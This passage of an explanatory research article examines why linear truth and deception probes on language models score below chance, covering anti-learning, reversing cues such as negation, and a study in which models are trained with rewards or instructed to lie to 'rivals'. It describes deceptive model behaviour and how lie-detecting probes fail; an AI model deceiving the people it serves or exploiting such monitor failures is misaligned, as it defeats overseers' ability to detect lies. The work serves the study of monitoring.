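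The similarity condition is also necessary for complete failure. *Data Mining Unlearnable Data Sets*, a patent application, states that on a finite dataset, all classifiers of this form, with a suitable cut-off, get every held-out example wrong if and only if each example is more similar to every example in the opposite class than to any other example in its own.

### More data helps, but a stronger penalty doesn't

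A penalty changes the weights αᵢ, but they stay non-negative and the two classes keep the same total weight, so the theorem applies at every penalty strength. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the difference of means, which also fails. Many nonlinear classifiers fail too, because the theorem still holds if the classifier replaces the dot product with any increasing function of it. Such a function doesn't change which pairs are more similar.

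More data helps. Kowalczyk simulated 2,000 rounds with 100 potential winners, 100 potential losers and 50 neutral players whose results never change. Classifiers trained on small random samples got almost everything wrong, while those trained on large samples ranked the rounds correctly.

One reason is that larger samples include more of the deciding players. A random sample of 200 rounds includes about 63% of them, and a sample of 1,000 includes about 99%. The other reason is a general rule that the total over all players is positive after a big win and negative after a big loss. The rule holds because the other active players in Kowalczyk's formula offset only 199/249 of the deciding player's change. This also means that the game is exactly zero-sum only without neutral players, although the paper describes it as exactly zero-sum. The four-player version has no such rule, so a linear probe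 trained on all four rounds would be at chance. The simulation somewhat overstates the recovery, because Kowalczyk tested every classifier on all 2,000 rounds, including its training rounds.

### The cancer data

Kowalczyk's main real-world evidence is a set of tumor samples from 25 patients with esophageal adenocarcinoma. The task was to use the activity of 9,857 genes before treatment to predict which patients would respond to chemotherapy and radiation. Several classifiers fitted the training patients almost perfectly, but their average AUROC on held-out patients was below 0.5. Decision trees, neural networks and other methods also averaged below 0.5.

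In *Validation of Anti-learnable Signature in Classification of Response to Chemoradiotherapy*, Kowalczyk, Greenawalt and colleagues tested whether this was luck by shuffling the patients' labels 1,000 times and repeating the cross-validation each time. When the classifier used many genes, the AUROC with the real labels was lower than in 99% of the shuffles. They got a similar result with 1,000 datasets of random numbers. But those datasets varied so widely that the researchers called anti-learning datasets "relatively abundant", which is a reason for caution about any single small dataset.

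The shuffles make simple guessing an unlikely explanation, and ordinary split dependence would have lowered the shuffled scores too. But the shuffles don't rule out a hidden balance in the real data, for example in the order the laboratory processed the samples. The researchers also singled out this dataset because its scores were strange. In the same study, classification scored above chance for patients with another type of esophageal cancer, with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

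A simulated competition between species produced curves much like those from the cancer data, so competition is a possible cause of the pattern, but the actual biological mechanism is unknown. The labels are also uncertain, since there are 11 responders and 14 non-responders in one paper but 14 good responders and 11 bad ones in the other. Swapping the two names wouldn't affect AUROC, because the classifier trains and tests on the same labels. A reversed classifier that predicted the response of new patients would be better evidence, but neither paper reports such a test.

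The effect can be small in other medical data. *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) reports test scores slightly but significantly below 50%.

### How likely is this in a language model?

Like these examples, probing often involves few training examples and thousands of dimensions. But even a weak truth direction could cancel the win-loss effect. With K players, opposite-label pairs are more similar than same-label pairs by 2/(K − 1) of a round's squared length, or about 1% for 200 players. An ordinary truth direction makes statements with the same label more alike and those with opposite labels less alike, so it would cancel this gap if it accounted for more than about 0.5% of each activation vector's squared length. The gap is larger with fewer players, but a modest training set would soon include all of them.

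Strong anti-learning therefore seems unlikely for properties with a clear linear direction, such as seven of the eight features in BlueDot's puzzle. It is more plausible for properties without one, especially if each new example depends on something that never appeared in training.

Dataset design is more likely to produce similar geometry. In contrast pairs, such as a statement and its negation, each example's closest neighbor often belongs to the other class. This resembles anti-learning, but only within pairs. Kowalczyk's theorem assumes that, across the whole dataset, examples with opposite labels are more alike than examples with the same label.

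The evidence for anti-learning comes from simulations and small biomedical datasets, and comparable evidence from language-model activations is missing. A convincing case would first show that the activations meet the similarity condition in *Data Mining Unlearnable Data Sets*, which is that unrelated statements with opposite labels are more alike, at least on average, than unrelated statements with the same label. It would then show that probes trained on small samples score below chance on newly written statements and recover as the training set grows. A below-chance score from a single split of a small dataset is not enough to establish anti-learning, because it has too many simpler explanations.

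## What happens when a cue reverses between training and test data?

Researchers often train a truth probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another, to test whether it generalizes beyond the wording of its training data. The probe can score far below chance, even on large, independent samples, if a cue accompanies true statements in training and false ones in the test. This is called an anti-correlated shift, and negation is the standard example. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe that responds to the link between Paris and France will rank false negated statements above true ones. More training statements of the same kind won't help, because the cue predicts truth in all of them.

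### A stable direction and a reversing one

A simple model shows when a reversing cue causes an inversion. Suppose that truth moves activations along two perpendicular directions. Along the first, true statements are at +p and false ones at −p in both training and test data. Along the second, true statements are at +q and false ones at −q in training, but the signs swap in the test data. Each direction has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and half of the statements are true.

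With plenty of training data, the weights of a difference-of-means probe are proportional to (p, q). In the test data, the average score of a true statement is then

p · p + q · (−q) = p² − q²

and that of a false statement is −(p² − q²). The noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ√(p² + q²). If we pick one true and one false statement at random, the gap between their scores averages 2(p² − q²), with a standard deviation of √2 · σ√(p² + q²). AUROC is the probability that this gap is positive:

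AUROC = Φ( √2 (p² − q²) / (σ√(p² + q²)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. On new statements of the same kind as the training data, the second cue still helps, so p² − q² becomes p² + q² and the AUROC is Φ(√2 · √(p² + q²)/σ). The table gives both AUROCs for p = 1 and σ = 1.

| Strength of the reversing cue (q) | AUROC on statements of the training kind | AUROC after the reversal |
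|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.995 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

In the last row, accuracy with a midway cut-off falls from 99% to 9%. As q grows, the probe gets better on familiar statements and worse on new ones. A researcher who selects probes by their scores on held-out data from the training distribution will therefore tend to pick one that inverts.

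If p is greater than q, the probe's AUROC falls after the reversal but stays above 0.5. With p = 2 and q = 1, it falls only from 0.999 to 0.97. Whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5 depends only on which cue is stronger, while the noise determines how far from 0.5 it is. When there is little noise, a small change in the cues' relative strength has a large effect. With p = 1 and σ = 0.2, raising q from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the AUROC after the reversal from 0.84 to 0.16, although the AUROC on statements like those in the training data stays at almost exactly 1.

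A cue that disappears lowers the AUROC less than one that reverses. If the second direction contained only noise in the test data, the AUROC in the last row would be 0.74 instead of 0.03. A test set can hide the inversion if it mixes statements where the cue works as it did in training with statements where it is reversed. With half of each, the overall AUROC would be 0.63, which looks like the result of a weak but working probe.

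Logistic regression and the difference of means can rely on different cues. *The Geometry of Truth* proves that when both classes follow bell curves of the same shape, logistic regression with unlimited data corrects the difference of means for the noise. If the noise in each direction is independent, this correction divides each weight by the noise variance in that direction. Suppose the stable cue is strong but noisy (p = 2, with a standard deviation of 3) and the reversing cue is weak but clean (q = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5). After the reversal, the difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of 0.76 and the logistic probe has an AUROC of 0.01.

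### Can a feature that never varies cause a reversal?

Marks argued that balancing the features that correlate with truth in the training data may not be enough, because a feature can cause problems even if it is the same in every training example.

Suppose a model's activations have one direction for whether a statement is true and another for whether it is true or contains a negation, but not both (the XOR of the two).

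| Statement | True? | Negated? | Exactly one of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chicago is in Madagascar | No | No | No |
| Chicago is not in Madagascar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chicago is not in the United States | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column matches the truth column in the first two rows and is its opposite in the other two. A probe trained only on statements without "not" therefore uses both directions, and the XOR direction's relation to truth reverses on negated statements. Truth is the stable cue of strength p, and the XOR is the reversing cue of strength q.

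Such a direction isn't surprising for negation, because the last column also records whether the city is in the country named, which a model would need to work out before judging a negated statement. But Marks also found XOR directions for pairs of features with no obvious use. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then probed LLaMA-2-13B for whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared. Linear probes were almost perfectly accurate. In the model with shuffled weights, they did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by detecting whether at least one of the two words appears. The XOR direction therefore seems to come from something the model learned.

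If such directions existed for every pair of features and were as strong as the features themselves, p would equal q for any change between training and test data. A sentiment probe trained on film reviews, for example, would perform at chance on product reviews. In practice, probes often carry over to new data at least partly, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Marks's own truth probe carried over well from "Alice:" statements to "Bob:" statements, but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

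Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that basic features are more salient than XORs, meaning that activations vary more along the basic features' directions. If the truth direction is twice as strong as the XOR direction, the probe will still classify nearly every statement correctly when the XOR reverses, but with less confidence. Here p = 2 and q = 1, and the average score of a true statement falls from 5 to 3. Shah suggested two reasons why basic features would be stronger. XORs may be side effects of other computations, in which case they should get weaker as they combine more features. Or they may be useful to the model, but less so than the basic features, so training devotes less of the model's capacity to them.

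Marks's data fit this reply. The largest axis of variation in the activations corresponded to the word "not" and the third largest to "Alice", while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth axis onward. Marks had already considered in the original argument that basic features might be stronger, but saw no obvious reason why they should be, and pointed out that a weaker XOR direction would still do some harm.

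They also disagreed about whether the problem is new. Shah considered it an ordinary case of two features that coincide in training. Marks agreed, but thought the number of possible features made the problem much harder to solve. A researcher can make sure that statements about China are not mostly true, but 20 basic features have more than a million XOR combinations, and nobody can balance a dataset for all of them. It is doubtful that models contain so many. A commenter repeated the test on a different model, putting "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews, and got at most 75% accuracy for the XOR of name and sentiment, no more than the simple baseline.

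### Likely text and true text

The probability a model assigns to text can also be a cue that reverses. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. The model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes the statement false.

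*The Geometry of Truth* tested whether truth probes detect only likely text. It trained probes on 10,000 passages that made no factual claim, to distinguish those ending in the most likely next token from those ending in the 100th most likely. These probes separated true from false statements well on the Spanish translation dataset, where likely statements are usually true, but did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements are usually false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized better, so the activations must contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

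Marks and Tegmark explain the pattern with two features much like those in the model above. One correlates with truth in both datasets, and the other, such as a close association between "Beijing" and "China", correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. Truth then has a different direction in each dataset. In the two-direction model, the directions are (p, q) and (p, −q), and the cosine of the angle between them is

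cos θ = (p² − q²) / (p² + q²)

If the reversing feature dominates, the directions are nearly opposite and their cosine is close to −1. If the two features are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular. If the stable feature dominates, the directions are nearly the same.

All three cases appeared in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the city statements and their negations separated into true and false along opposite directions. These directions then rotated to become perpendicular and lined up in later layers. Model size had a similar effect on number comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" grouped by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. They separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and along a shared direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

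### Negated statements

The first well-known failures on negation predate these explanations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to their forum summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. One method, by Azaria and Mitchell, trained a small neural network on labeled statements, and the network failed on statements containing "not". The other, by Burns and colleagues, used no labels and looked for a direction that separates statements from their opposites.

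Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. One difficulty is that simple true statements are usually widely believed and easy to verify, so a probe could learn any of these properties. Researchers call it perfect aliasing when two possible meanings of the label agree on every training example. A training set without negations has this problem because the labels for "this statement is true" and "this city is in this country" match on every example.

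In *Truth is universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found a general truth direction, along which true and false statements separate in the same order with or without "not", and a polarity-sensitive direction, along which "not" reverses the order. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two. A classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. On this account, the earlier probes failed because they learned the wrong mixture, although a better direction was available.

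Later work found that the mixture depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

| Model (base and chat versions) | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
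| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 (base), 6 (chat) |

The failures in the smallest model look more like inverted predictions than chance performance. If its probes had been performing at chance and the topics were independent, all six scores would have been at or below 0.5 only about 1.6% of the time. For models from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward, all four kinds of probe performed about equally well, so Bao and colleagues attributed the inconsistency to the language model rather than the probing method.

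That conclusion is limited because an AUROC barely above 0.5 counts as a success, so a successful topic may still have a nearly useless probe. The probes also used only one layer of each model, chosen by how well it separated true from false statements. A weaker model might form a consistent representation of truth in a later layer, or its chosen layer might fall at a different stage of the computation.

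Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that how well a probe generalizes to negated statements can depend heavily on the layer. They trained logistic probes on 1,116 city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on held-out city statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every pair of true and false statements in the wrong order. Probes from the middle layers generalized well to negated statements.

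The two directions from *Truth is universal* account for this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

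If these shares are proportional to p² and q², then q is about 1.9 times p at layer 7, close to the ratio in the last row of the first table. A nearly perfect training score implies low noise, so the formula gives an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, the two strong cues cancel exactly and the formula gives about 0.5, the same score a probe would get if it had learned nothing.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity (whether a sentence contains "not"). Polarity alone can't explain an AUROC of 0, because every negated statement has the same polarity and a probe using only that couldn't rank one above another. The probes must respond to something that differs between true and false negated statements, most likely the association between city and country. Memorizing city-country pairs could also lower the score, but it wouldn't by itself make the probes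 nearly perfect on held-out city statements.

These tests all use frozen probes, which a researcher fits once and applies unchanged. Refitting a probe on the negated statements would instead test whether the information is still present in the activations. In the two-direction model, refitting restores the AUROC to 0.999, because the reversal changes what a direction means without removing any information.

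In real models, unusual wording can also remove information. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by negating them automatically, adding typos, rearranging their word order or translating them into French and Spanish, then trained and tested probes on the altered statements. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple true and false statements in their original wording, but the score declined as the altered text became less predictable to the model. A reversed cue can't explain this decline, because a probe refitted on the altered statements can adapt to the reversal. When a frozen probe does badly on altered statements, a reversed cue and lost information may both be present, and comparing the frozen probe with a refitted one helps to separate them.

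### When the label itself reverses

A reversal can also come from how researchers define the positive class. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) paired true and false statements with a prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Since the model was told to be dishonest, they labeled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

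A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, in which true means honest. The probe had learned to give false statements the higher score, as its training labels required, and partly kept doing so when the definition of honesty changed. A general inability to transfer doesn't explain the result, because probes trained on any one of the five types of ordinary statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) generalized well to the others.

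If the probe had used only truth, its AUROC on ordinary statements would have been close to 0. Activations under the dishonest prompt may contain other cues, such as whether a statement follows the instruction, that wouldn't carry over to ordinary statements. Probes trained on ordinary statements and tested on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.55, close to chance. The two-direction model gives the same score whichever dataset is used for training, so it is too simple to explain the difference.

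Nevertheless, the angle between probes predicted transfer extremely well once Ying and colleagues measured it appropriately. Their models' activations have 8,192 dimensions, but almost all the variation lies in fewer than 100 of them. An ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, including those along which the activations barely vary and which therefore can't affect the ranking. They replaced it with

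cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

where w_A is the probe under test, w_B is a probe trained on the test dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

In the invented example with p = 1, q = 2 and σ = 1, the ordinary cosine between the two directions is −0.60, which suggests a partial reversal. The reweighted cosine is −0.88, which better matches an AUROC of 0.03. A researcher with labeled data from both conditions can use the reweighted cosine to tell an opposed direction from an unrelated one. Probes trained on the ordinary types of truth also transferred poorly to sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Their scores there were somewhat above chance, so the directions were closer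 to unrelated than to opposed.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, and it performed well on every one, including expectation-inverted lying. This joint probe has to score true statements higher than false ones under ordinary conditions and lower under the dishonest prompt. If the prompt and the truth of the statement each only added a fixed vector to the activations, no linear probe could do both, for the same reason that it can't solve XOR. The activations must therefore also contain information about the combination of the two, as Marks's argument requires, at least for a combination that could matter to the model's behavior.

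### When the wording alone reverses

A probe can invert even if the language model contributes nothing to the reversal. The table compares the accuracy of Garg's text-only classifiers and the published difference-of-means truth probes from *The Geometry of Truth* when the test data differ from the training data. Half or very nearly half of the statements in each test set are true.

| Training data | Test data | Text-only classifier | Probe on LLaMA-2-13B | Probe on LLaMA-2-70B |
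|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

In the first row, the cue that reverses is purely in the wording. The statements compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, written as words. If a statement begins with "Ninety-one is larger than", it is probably true, and if it begins with "Fifty-two is larger than", it is probably false. A text-only classifier can learn this without understanding numbers, and it was 99% accurate on held-out "larger than" statements. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the rule, and the classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong.

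The 13-billion-parameter model's probe did almost as badly, with 7%. Activations that merely recorded which number came first and how large it was would produce the same score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model represents "smaller than" statements in an inverted way. The larger model's 55% is close to chance but far above the 0% that the wording alone produces, so its probe must also use something that doesn't reverse.

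The text-only classifier scored 35% in the second row because it had memorized city-country pairs. Memorization explains the 70-billion-parameter model's probe less well, although its score of 37% is almost the same. A difference-of-means probe is poorly suited to memorizing individual pairs, as is Garg's linear text classifier. The probe more likely picked up the model's own knowledge of which cities and countries belong together. Two nearly equal scores below chance can have different causes, and a text-only baseline shows only that wording is sufficient to produce such a score.

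The same row also complicates the claim that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The larger LLaMA-2 model did much worse than the smaller one on negated cities, although it did better on the number comparisons. The choice of layer may partly explain these results, since each figure comes from a single layer.

Garg normally treats the text-only score as a floor and reports how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the probe closes. This measure is misleading when the floor is far below chance. In the first row, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe would count as closing 7% of the gap, even though it got 93% of the statements wrong. For such cases, Garg instead compares the probe's score with both the text-only score and chance.

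The last two rows are much better evidence that the probes detect truth. Text-only classifiers were at chance on translations, since the wording of number comparisons and city statements contains no information about what Spanish words mean. The probes were at least 96% accurate, so they must have used information stored in the model. In both rows, the training data contained statements of opposite kinds.

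### Training on statements and their opposites

Adding reversed examples to the training data can cancel out the unreliable cue. Suppose a share r of the training examples are reversed, with equal numbers of true and false statements among both the reversed and the ordinary examples. The average difference between the classes along the second direction shrinks from q to (1 − 2r)q, while the difference along the first direction stays at p. At r = 50%, a difference-of-means probe gives the second direction no weight. The table shows the effect for p = 1, q = 2 and σ = 1.

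| Share of reversed examples in training | AUROC on original statements | AUROC on reversed statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.998 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding a few reversed examples to the training set hardly helps this kind of probe. In this case, they must make up more than 37.5% of the set to lift the AUROC above 0.5. With a fully balanced set, the probe loses a cue that worked very well on the original statements.

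A probe that accounts for noise needs fewer reversed examples. When the second cue has different signs across training examples, it varies widely within each class, so the probe treats it as noise and gives it less weight. Marks and Tegmark's noise-corrected version of the difference of means would reach an AUROC of 0.67 on the reversed statements with 20% of them in training, compared with 0.10 for the plain version.

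As with topics, the labels must be balanced within each kind of statement. Otherwise, the word "not" would become a cue that could reverse in other data.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, adding negated city statements helped mainly on negated Spanish translations, so the probe may have gained simply from seeing the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, although most of the test sets didn't resemble number comparisons. Familiarity with the test sentences can't explain that improvement, so it fits the cancellation argument better. For the 70-billion-parameter model, however, difference-of-means probes trained on cities and their negations performed poorly on average across the test sets, and this exception is unexplained.

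A probe that generalizes better doesn't necessarily find the direction that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far this moved the model toward calling them true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model treated the false statements like true ones. For difference-of-means probes on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. But adding "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the probe became more accurate on statements about Spanish words. Ying and colleagues similarly found that, in an 8-billion-parameter model, steering along most directions specific to one type of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering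 along a direction shared by all types slightly reduced it.

Balancing the training data also protects only against the reversals included in that data. A direction that works on statements with and without "not" may still be a mixture of truth and another feature that matches truth in every training example. For example, if all the training statements are in English, the XOR of "true" and "written in French" matches truth on all of them, and the probe could fail or invert on French statements. Researchers who want to use a probe in a new language, format or setting therefore need labeled examples from that setting, either for training or at least to check whether the probe ranks true statements above false ones.

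## Does an inverted truth probe show that the model has hidden the truth?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe's below-chance score doesn't support the conclusion that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Suppose a probe works almost perfectly while a model answers honestly, but scores far below chance in conversations with certain users after the model learns to lie to them. If the probe was trained only on honest answers, it may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which changes when the model is supposed to lie.

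An inverted probe still carries information about the label, so its score is evidence against a complete loss of information. It is harder to tell whether that information reflects the truth or the false answer the model is about to give.

### The ally-and-rival game

Jayabahu studied this question with a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells allies the true bit and rivals the opposite.

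In the main version, the user also supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit. Each trial has four labels, shown here for a secret bit of 1 and the code above:

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | The value in the system prompt | 1 | 1 |
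| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | Whether the letter for that answer comes first or second in the alphabet | First (K) | Second (L) |
| Actual answer | The bit that the model's letter stands for | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Some of the models learned to deceive rivals through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. In the original scheme, a false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a true one lost 2. Other models had no such training and were only instructed, in the system prompt, to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained logistic probes on the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

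### One probe with two meanings

On every ally trial, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. If one probe is trained on these trials to predict the true bit and another to predict the prescribed answer, both are trained on the same activations and labels, so they end up with the same weights. The two variables are perfectly aliased, which resembles the problem with truth probes trained only on statements without "not".

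On rival trials, a probe that reads the true bit should keep working, while one that reads the prescribed answer should invert. Ally trials can't distinguish these two interpretations, no matter how many the researcher collects or how well the probe does on held-out ones.

The two readings are also tied together by arithmetic. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Reversing the labels changes AUROC in the same way as reversing the scores, from a to 1 − a, so

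AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth thus has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This identity follows from the labels and would hold just as exactly if the scores were random numbers, so it isn't a finding about language models. Jayabahu checked it on 751 combinations of layer and experimental condition. The largest deviation was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, so the check confirms only that the code works.

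In a third reading, the probe appears to follow the task's rule but is instead following what the model is about to say. If the model plays perfectly, its answer equals the prescribed answer on every trial.

### Training on allies and rivals together

Mixed fitting fixes this by training the probe on both ally and rival trials, always labeled with the true bit. The true bit and the prescribed answer differ on about half of these training examples, so a probe that reads only the prescribed answer can't fit the labels. The table compares the two kinds of probe at the final layer, on the same held-out rival trials.

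| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, mixed fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three training runs) | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (other training settings) | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
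| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the three Gemma runs in the first row, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006, while the mixed probe scored exactly 1.000 each time. The true bit was therefore still readable in activations where the ally-trained probe ranked nearly everything backwards. The ally-trained probes also worked on rival trials at earlier layers. In Gemma, they began to fail only around layer 24 of 42.

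In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the directions of the mixed probe and the ally-trained probe was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer. It would be −1 if the mixed probe were just the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. The mixed probe also needs some further information about the true bit itself, beyond the prescribed answer and whether the user is a rival, because the bit is the XOR of those two features and a linear probe can't compute an XOR from them alone.

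The last two rows show that perfect aliasing doesn't always invert a probe. When Jayabahu separated the trials by true bit, this Llama model had always told rivals 1 and Mistral had always told them 0, so the models' apparent deception rates of about half are misleading. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the true bit, so a probe that followed it would have inverted, but neither model's probe did.

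One possible explanation is that the ally-trained probes read a mixture of the true bit and the model's upcoming answer. If the answer never varies, only the true bit affects how the probe ranks trials. The instructed Gemma model is harder to explain this way. It told rivals the truth on 20.3% of trials, so a probe that matched its answers would have an AUROC of about 0.20, well above the actual 0.015. A probe could score lower if it read how strongly the model leans toward each answer. The best test would compare the probe's output with both the prescribed and the actual answer on trials where the model makes a mistake, but Jayabahu doesn't report this comparison.

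The mixed probes were also trained on more data, about 700 examples compared with about 350 for the ally-trained probes. More ally trials would not have separated the two labels, but without a comparison at equal size, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating them. Mixed fitting also needs rival trials with known answers, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

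### When the model has to work out the truth

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. The mixed probe may be reading a copy of the bit left over from the prompt, which would be little evidence of what the model has concluded. The game also guarantees that the model retains some information about the bit. If 0 and 1 are equally common, a model can give rivals the wrong bit every time only by using the right one.

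Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other trials use "more than". Across trials, the bit is the XOR of two features: which queue is longer and whether the rule uses "fewer than" or "more than".

In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. Separate probes could read both inputs to the comparison perfectly at layers 8 and 16, where the truth probe still failed, so the linear probe apparently couldn't do the comparison by itself. A mixed probe trained on two question templates also recovered the bit on two others, with AUROCs between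 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 onward, but all four templates require the same kind of comparison.

The inversion was weaker in this version. The lowest AUROC of an ally-trained probe was 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. Both models were also worse at the game. Gemma deceived rivals on only 54.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on 73.3%, while Qwen2.5-14B deceived rivals on only 63.9% and answered allies correctly on 86.3%. Three attempts to train a model to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit failed. The AUROC near 0 in a model that has learned to lie reliably therefore comes only from the game in which the prompt states the truth.

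The same task also produced a complete inversion unrelated to deception. Jayabahu trained a probe only on questions with "more than", where the bit depends on which quantity is larger. On questions with "fewer than", its AUROC was 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. A probe retrained on those questions scored 1.000, so the activations still contained the information.

### Readable information may not be used

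A probe can read the true bit even if the model doesn't use it. Jayabahu looked for an effect on behavior by steering, which means adding each probe's direction to the activations, while the model answered rivals.

Without steering, the instructed Gemma model gave rivals a true answer on 41.9% of trials when the bit was 1 and on none when it was 0. Steering at layer 32 along the ally-trained direction changed the first figure to between 16% and 93%, depending on the steering's strength and sign. Steering along the mixed direction changed it only to between 37% and 52%, even though that direction was better for reading the truth. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the mixed direction never made more than 2 of 1,000 answers true, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

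Even the larger effect is hard to interpret, because pushing every activation toward "1" produces more true answers when the bit is 1 and more false ones when it is 0, whether the direction represents the true bit or a preference for one answer. In the inferred-bit task, where the true-answer rates for both bit values had room to change, steering along the ally-trained direction usually raised one and lowered the other.

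Removing a direction was no more conclusive. It hardly changed the model's answers, but a newly trained probe could still read the bit from the remaining activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model needed that information. Replacing all the activations at one position with those from an ally trial flipped nearly every answer, but this changes the model's information about both the user and the bit.

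### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Researchers often train deception probes by giving a model two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. The training label records which prompt the model received, but the researchers want to detect lying. The label matches whether the model lied only if the model followed the prompt.

Jayabahu calculates how often they agree. Suppose equal numbers of trials use each prompt, every answer is either true or false, and the deceptive prompt calls for a lie on every trial. Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the rates at which the model lies under each prompt. Under the honest prompt, the labels agree when the model doesn't lie. Under the deceptive prompt, they agree when it does. The overall rate, called the aliasing rate, is therefore

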